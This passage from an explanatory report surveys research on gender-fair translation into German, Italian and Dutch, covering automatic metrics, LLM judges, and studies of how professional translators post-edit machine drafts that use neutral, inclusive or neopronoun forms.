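A rewriter also needs the English text, because a masculine noun in the translation may be only the system's default. The translation may also have lost a neopronoun, as in *seine Betreuerin*, where nothing shows that the English had *xyr*. A translation system could avoid this by putting a placeholder in the sentence and later filling it from a table of forms. Piergentili et al. describe a small 2020 experiment that did this for articles and endings in German and Spanish. For *xyr*, the placeholder would have to record the grammatical form as well as the person, and the user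 would choose between *xiese* and *Robins*.

### What automatic scores miss

Automatic metrics such as BLEU usually compare a translation with a human reference. COMET scores whether the meaning is the same, using a neural network trained on human ratings. Neither measures gender-fair language well, because a sentence can be mostly correct even if every word for a person is wrong.

In the French test, the four models' average COMET scores were 89.7 for masculine sentences, 88.6 for feminine ones and 85.8 for inclusive ones, although almost none of the translations in the last group used an inclusive form. In the mGeNTE study, average scores on a version of COMET were 0.95 to 0.96 (out of 1) for German, Spanish and Italian, although the models often failed to translate neutrally. BLEU is more sensitive to a wrong ending, but it also penalises good alternatives. When three professional translators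 neutralised the same sentences for mGeNTE, they all chose the same wording in only 9 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the language.

Savoldi and her co-authors add that automatic quality metrics such as COMET can favour masculine forms. *FairQE* (2026) tries to reduce this bias with several language-model agents. One agent finds the gender cues in the source, and others produce versions of the translation that differ only in gendered words.

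Human judges are more reliable, but the studies used few of them. In the study by Lardelli and colleagues, one researcher classified the German translations, and a second person who checked some of them agreed almost perfectly. The native speakers who judged the commercial systems in 2023 had a harder task, because they also rated grammar and meaning. Pairs of them agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 for German and 0.69 for Italian (1 is perfect agreement).

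Language models can now do some of this judging. In a 2024 sample of 215 German translations, 26 were neutral, and GPT-4 identified only 3 of them. For mGeNTE, GPT-4o was given eight worked examples and had to list every phrase about a person, with its gender, before judging a translation. It agreed with native speakers on 92 per cent of 1,000 translations, and on 89 per cent of those in German and Greek. That is good enough to compare systems, but not to approve an individual official letter.

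A single label for a whole sentence can also hide what went wrong. In *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) instead had annotators mark gender word by word in the English and the Italian, and number each person mentioned so that they could be followed through the sentence. They found that mBART and TowerInstruct overused the masculine. One of their examples begins "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice." In the Italian, the same person is described as *asciutta* ("dry", feminine) in the first half of the sentence and *bravo* ("good", masculine) in the second.

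## Post-editing and translation by professional translators

A translator who gets a machine draft full of masculine nouns can correct it (post-editing) or ignore it and translate from scratch. Experiments with small groups of professionals translating into German have recorded how long each method takes, how hard the translators find it and what mistakes they make.

### The work step by step

The steps are much the same with or without a draft:

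1. Agree on a strategy with the client, down to details such as star or colon and *der\*die* or *die\*der*.
2. Mark every reference to a person in the English text.
3. Decide for each one whether to keep a stated gender, use neutral wording or write an inclusive or new form.
4. Adjust the articles, adjectives and pronouns that agree with each changed noun.
5. Read the German through on its own, looking for forms that don't match.

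The client matters because no strategy suits every text. In *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation*, Gromann, Lardelli and colleagues (2023) describe a three-day workshop in Austria with ten translators, six machine translation specialists and five queer and nonbinary people. The participants agreed that the right strategy depends on the context and that translators should ideally ask people which forms they use. They also recognized that translators can't do this for a mixed group, and they wanted translation software that lets users choose the strategy.

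Suppose Jim is nonbinary and uses *they*, and the English is "Jim is a fierce pirate who is hunting the people that killed their family. The other sailors admire them for it." A German draft with the usual faults would be *Jim ist ein grimmiger Pirat, der die Leute jagt, die ihre Familie getötet haben. Die anderen Matrosen bewundern sie dafür.* This turns Jim into a man. A German reader would also take *ihre* and *sie* as plurals and conclude that the people killed their own family and that the sailors admire those people for it.

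| Strategy | German text |
|---|---|
| Neutral rewording | Jim ist grimmig, lebt von der Piraterie und jagt die Leute, die Jims Familie getötet haben. Die übrige Besatzung bewundert Jim dafür. |
| Gender star | Jim ist ein\*e grimmige\*r Pirat\*in, der\*die die Leute jagt, die seine\*ihre Familie getötet haben. Die anderen Matros\*innen bewundern ihn\*sie dafür. |
| Neosystem (ens) | Jim ist einens grimmig Piratens, dens die Leute jagt, die ens Familie getötet haben. Die übrige Besatzung bewundert ens dafür. |

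*Jim* and *die Leute* ("the people") need no change. In the neutral version, "lives by piracy" replaces the noun *Pirat*, so there is no article or relative pronoun to fix. The adjective *grimmig* ("fierce") also takes no ending after *ist*, but Jim's name appears three times in two sentences. With the star, the translator has to change *Pirat* and three other words, and *der\*die die Leute* is awkward to read aloud. In the ens system, the adjective has no ending, and *ens* serves as both object and possessive. The translator can still use the neutral *Besatzung* ("crew") for the sailors and keep the new forms for Jim.

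### Which forms translators prefer

The ens forms in the table follow a similar sentence in a survey by Balducci Paolucci, Lardelli and Gromann (2023), in *Gender-Fair Language in Translation*. Ten language professionals read four short English texts about nonbinary people, each with four German versions. Two versions used neosystems. One used ens and the other used the more elaborate Sylvain system, which has its own case endings. The remaining two put a colon in nouns and used either *si:er* (from *sie* and *er*) or the neopronoun *xier*. For each text, participants chose the best and worst versions and rated both.

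| Version | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Average rating when chosen (−4 to +4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ens | 5 | 11 | −1.00 |
| Sylvain | 1 | 28 | −1.97 |
| Colon with *si:er* | 20 | 0 | 2.05 |
| Colon with *xier* | 14 | 1 | 2.13 |

Translators in the survey chose *si:er* as their favourite more often than *xier*, and never as the worst. Balducci Paolucci and her co-authors name *xier* the winner because of its average rating, but that average covers only the times somebody chose it. The survey is stronger evidence that translators prefer the colon to a neosystem than that they prefer one pronoun to the other.

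The colon versions may also have had an advantage. In the one sentence that the researchers print in full, both leave out the word for "fierce", which would have needed another colon. This makes them shorter and easier to read, although all four versions were supposed to differ only in strategy and three experts had checked them.

Even the favourites scored only about 3 out of 5 for readability. One participant said the ens text looked like Dutch, and others said nobody could follow the Sylvain text without the English. Several found the forms easier by the last text. Familiarity may matter a great deal, since Balducci Paolucci and colleagues report that participants in an earlier workshop chose ens for their exercises after a thorough introduction. The survey did not offer neutral rewording, and it asked participants to judge finished texts, which is easier than writing them.

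### Correcting a machine draft

In *Gender-Fair Post-Editing*, Lardelli and Gromann (2023) had six professional translators each post-edit three English-to-German drafts of about 150 words, all about nonbinary actors and characters in television series. The translators had to use neutral rewording for the first text, inclusive characters for the second and a neosystem for the third, but could choose the particular forms from a handout. The researchers recorded the translators' screens and interviewed them afterwards. Five of the six already used gender-fair language at work. The sixth translated patents, where clients don't want it.

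DeepL produced the drafts in July 2022. The three texts contained 31 phrases that referred to people in ways that could reveal gender, and DeepL got 26 of them wrong, mostly by misgendering nonbinary people or translating singular *they* as a plural.

Most participants found inclusive characters the easiest strategy and neosystems the hardest. One said the neosystem took so much concentration that little was left for the rest of the translation. Neutral rewording was manageable, but five of the six struggled with "student", because the usual neutral word, *Studierende*, refers to university students and the text was about a school. The star was difficult to use in "doctor", because the feminine *Ärztin* changes the first vowel of *Arzt*, so a writer can't just add an ending. Four participants said they had to think of the masculine and feminine forms before they could write an inclusive one.

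Five translators would rather have combined neutral wording with inclusive characters. The same number thought post-editing made them faster, though only one said they would use machine translation for similar texts again.

### Did the draft save time?

Answering this requires a comparison with people who translated without a machine draft. Lardelli's *Gender-fair language in translation and post-editing* (2025), a book based on a doctoral thesis, covers twelve professionals who worked on three short texts using the same three strategies. Six post-edited machine translations, and they appear to be the six post-editors described above. The other six translated without machine translation. The table gives the time taken for each text in minutes and seconds.

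| Strategy | Post-editing, mean | Post-editing, median | Translating from scratch, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewording | 19:59 | 19:58 | 28:11 |
| Inclusive characters | 17:49 | 20:12 | 27:48 |
| Neosystem | 24:04 | 21:00 | 33:21 |

On these figures, the draft saved between seven and a half and twelve minutes per text, or roughly 27 to 37 per cent. But the two groups consisted of different people. The post-editors included the two most experienced translators in the project and had rated gender-fair language as easier than the other group did. With six people in each group, a few fast workers could account for much of the gap. The fastest post-editor needed about ten minutes for every text, while others needed more than twenty.

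Post-editing took clearly longer on average with neosystems than with the other strategies, but in this group of six, two people who took about 35 minutes account for nearly all of the difference. The other four took between 11 and 21 minutes, and the median is only a minute longer than for the other strategies. The difference between strategies was not statistically significant in either group. Everyone did the neosystem text last, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

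Time doesn't capture all the effort. The people translating from scratch looked something up a median of 25.5 times during the neosystem text, against 4.5 for neutral rewording and 4 for inclusive characters. They also changed their text more often. Neutral rewording led to the most pauses, with a median of ten lasting at least three seconds, probably because people had to think of a word instead of looking up an ending in a handout. One translator stopped for 38 seconds over "actor and musician", tried and deleted several solutions, and settled on *Musikmensch* ("music person"), which leaves out the acting.

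Lardelli's article *Faster, but not less demanding* (2025) compares twelve professionals in the same way and comes from the same thesis, so it does not independently confirm the book. It concludes that post-editing is usually faster but that people still find it demanding. The analysis found no significant differences in the translation process and only some in the number of mistakes.

In a larger study of ordinary post-editing, Terribile analysed data from professional translation work and found that post-editing is not always faster than translating from scratch, and that the amount of text a translator changes is a poor indicator of speed. Terribile therefore warns agencies against paying post-editors by the number of changes. The finding about speed also fits gender-fair work, where finding a neutral word for *nanny* may take minutes and change only one word.

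In *What the Harm?* (2024), 90 people corrected the gender in machine translations into several languages. Changing a text to feminine forms took significantly more time and editing than changing it to masculine ones, which shows that people spend extra time correcting the masculine default. The study covers only women and men, but its sample is much larger.

### The mistakes people made

Post-editors removed most of DeepL's errors. DeepL had mistranslated 26 of 31 phrases (84 per cent). In the six finished versions of each text, only 10 of 186 phrases still misgendered someone or used the generic masculine. But the post-editors also introduced new mistakes, mostly in the neosystem text. The table compares the post-editors with the people who translated without a draft.

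| Mistake | With a draft | Without a draft | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misgendering | 7 | 8 | Often no everyday neutral word |
| Generic masculine | 3 | Not counted separately | Perhaps left over from the draft |
| Singular *they* translated as a plural | None reported | 4 | Misreading the English |
| *Studierende* for school students | None reported | 6 | Search for a neutral word |
| *Arzt:Ärztin* and similar | None reported | 4 | Irregular feminine noun |
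| Wrong form in a neosystem | 35 per cent of segments | 18 in 60 phrases | Unfamiliar forms |

Translators who post-edited a DeepL draft misgendered people about as often as those who worked without one, so there is no sign that a biased draft leads professionals to misgender more. Six of the seven cases in the post-edited texts concerned one word, *nanny*. The usual German word, *Kindermädchen*, contains the word for "girl", and the borrowed *Nanny* is grammatically feminine. *Kinderbetreuer* takes gender-fair endings easily but means something closer to "childcare worker". Most of the translators without a draft also struggled with *nanny*, so the cause was the German vocabulary and not DeepL.

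Only three masculine nouns remained in the post-edited texts, and these are the most likely sign of the machine draft's influence. Translating *they* as a plural is a typical machine error, but the post-editors reportedly corrected every case, while people translating without a draft made the mistake four times.

Translators' mistakes with neosystems come at least as much from using unfamiliar forms for the first time as from the complexity of a particular system. Most post-editors chose the elaborate Sylvain system and most of the other translators chose ens, but both groups got about a third of the phrases wrong. The one post-editor who chose ens made no mistakes, but one person is too little evidence to recommend it.

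People also had trouble deciding which words the new forms should affect. One post-editor wrote *dais Kinder* for "the children", although *die Kinder* is already neutral. One translator wondered whether the adjective in "complicated existence" needed a new ending because the existence belonged to a nonbinary character, but rightly left it alone, since the adjective agrees with *existence*. Another translator got an adjective ending wrong when using the gender star.

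#### Mixing strategies

Post-editors sometimes mixed the two approaches deliberately. In the star text, they used neutral rewording for 17 phrases. For example, they wrote *Ärzteteam* ("team of doctors") to avoid the problem with *Arzt*, though this is not fully neutral because it contains the masculine plural *Ärzte*. In the rewording text, some post-editors used inclusive characters, which the instructions did not allow.

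The post-editors' spelling was inconsistent. The five who chose the star wrote the article before *Schauspieler\*in* ("actor") as *die\*der*, *der\*die*, *der/die* or the fused *die\*r*. The sixth used a colon in nouns and a slash in articles. Lardelli and Gromann judged all of these solutions usable, but recommend putting the feminine first and keeping to one character within a text. Readers will notice if the forms change from one paragraph to the next, but a client's style guide could prevent such changes.

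#### Mistakes in published translations

Professionals working under ordinary conditions make similar mistakes. Lardelli and Gromann summarise research on the series *One Day at a Time*, in which three of the four Spanish versions referred to a nonbinary character with feminine forms, a literal translation of singular *they*, or both. Only the dubbed version for Spain used the neopronoun *elle*. Polish versions of three other series left out the characters' gender identity. Lardelli and Gromann also found frequent misgendering in German and Italian news reports of Demi Lovato's coming out, especially in the Italian ones. Without interviews or screen recordings, readers of such reports can't tell whether the writer misunderstood *they*, didn't know a better form or followed an editor's orders.

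### People and machines on the same text

Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem examined 36 uses of singular *they* for Cal, a nonbinary character in the series *Sex Education*, comparing Netflix's Dutch subtitles with translations that the system ModernMT Lite produced in April 2025. The study appeared in the proceedings of the European Association for Machine Translation's *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026).

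| Translation of singular *they* | Netflix subtitles | ModernMT Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary pronoun | 29 | 7 |
| Reflexive, omission or rewording | 7 | 3 |
| Plural pronoun, wrong here | 0 | 26 |

Even the machine's seven apparent successes may be accidental, because it used *hen* and *hun*, which are also ordinary Dutch plural forms. The human subtitles never made this kind of error, but they were inconsistent. When Cal was the grammatical subject, they used *hen* twelve times and *die* four times, although earlier research suggests that Dutch speakers prefer *die* as a subject.

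Daems and her co-authors then showed viewers a clip with one of three sets of subtitles, without telling them where the pronouns came from. Viewers found the machine's plural pronouns the least suitable. A general audience might have judged the subtitles differently, because the researchers recruited viewers through their own contacts, and most were under 36 and knew about nonbinary people.

ModernMT is a translation system, not a language model that follows instructions. No study appears to have given the same German texts to professional translators and to a rewriter or a prompted language model. The German translators' error rates can't be compared with models' scores, because the texts, the permitted forms and the definition of a mistake all differ.

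### Newer drafts

The DeepL drafts date from July 2022, earlier than the publication dates suggest. Lardelli defended the thesis behind the book in September 2024, according to the University of Graz's *Wir gratulieren Manuel Lardelli zum Doktortitel!* (2024). The experiment therefore measures how well people correct a system that hardly ever produced gender-fair German, whereas today's chatbots will at least try when asked.

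In a later paper in the EAMT proceedings, Lardelli compares 12 translations by conventional systems with 16 by language models, all from an experiment in which 12 people translated German fiction with nonbinary characters into Italian. The conventional systems often made the same person masculine in one sentence and feminine in the next. The language models tried neutral wording and the schwa, but the content of the text led them to use too many feminine forms. They also invented impossible words, especially for the short object pronouns that Italian places before verbs or attaches to them.

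A translator post-editing a draft from an older system knows that nearly every reference to a person needs correcting. In a newer system's draft, much of the text may already be right, but the remaining errors are harder to spot among plausible new forms. The savings and error rates from 2022 may therefore be too high or too low for newer drafts.

Software could do some of the correcting. Fairslator, a tool that Michal Měchura is rebuilding at the University of Vienna, looks for places where a translation system has made an arbitrary choice, asks the user who is meant and rewrites the sentence to match. The current prototype covers translation from English into German, French, Czech and Irish. Měchura wants post-editors to be able to accept or reject each rewrite with one click, so that they would still make the decisions about people but be spared most of the work on word endings.

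Sofie Decock of Ghent University reports in the same proceedings that targeted lessons in nonbinary language made interpreters significantly more fluent and accurate. Interpreters have to produce the forms while listening and can't consult a handout the way the German translators did throughout the neosystem text.
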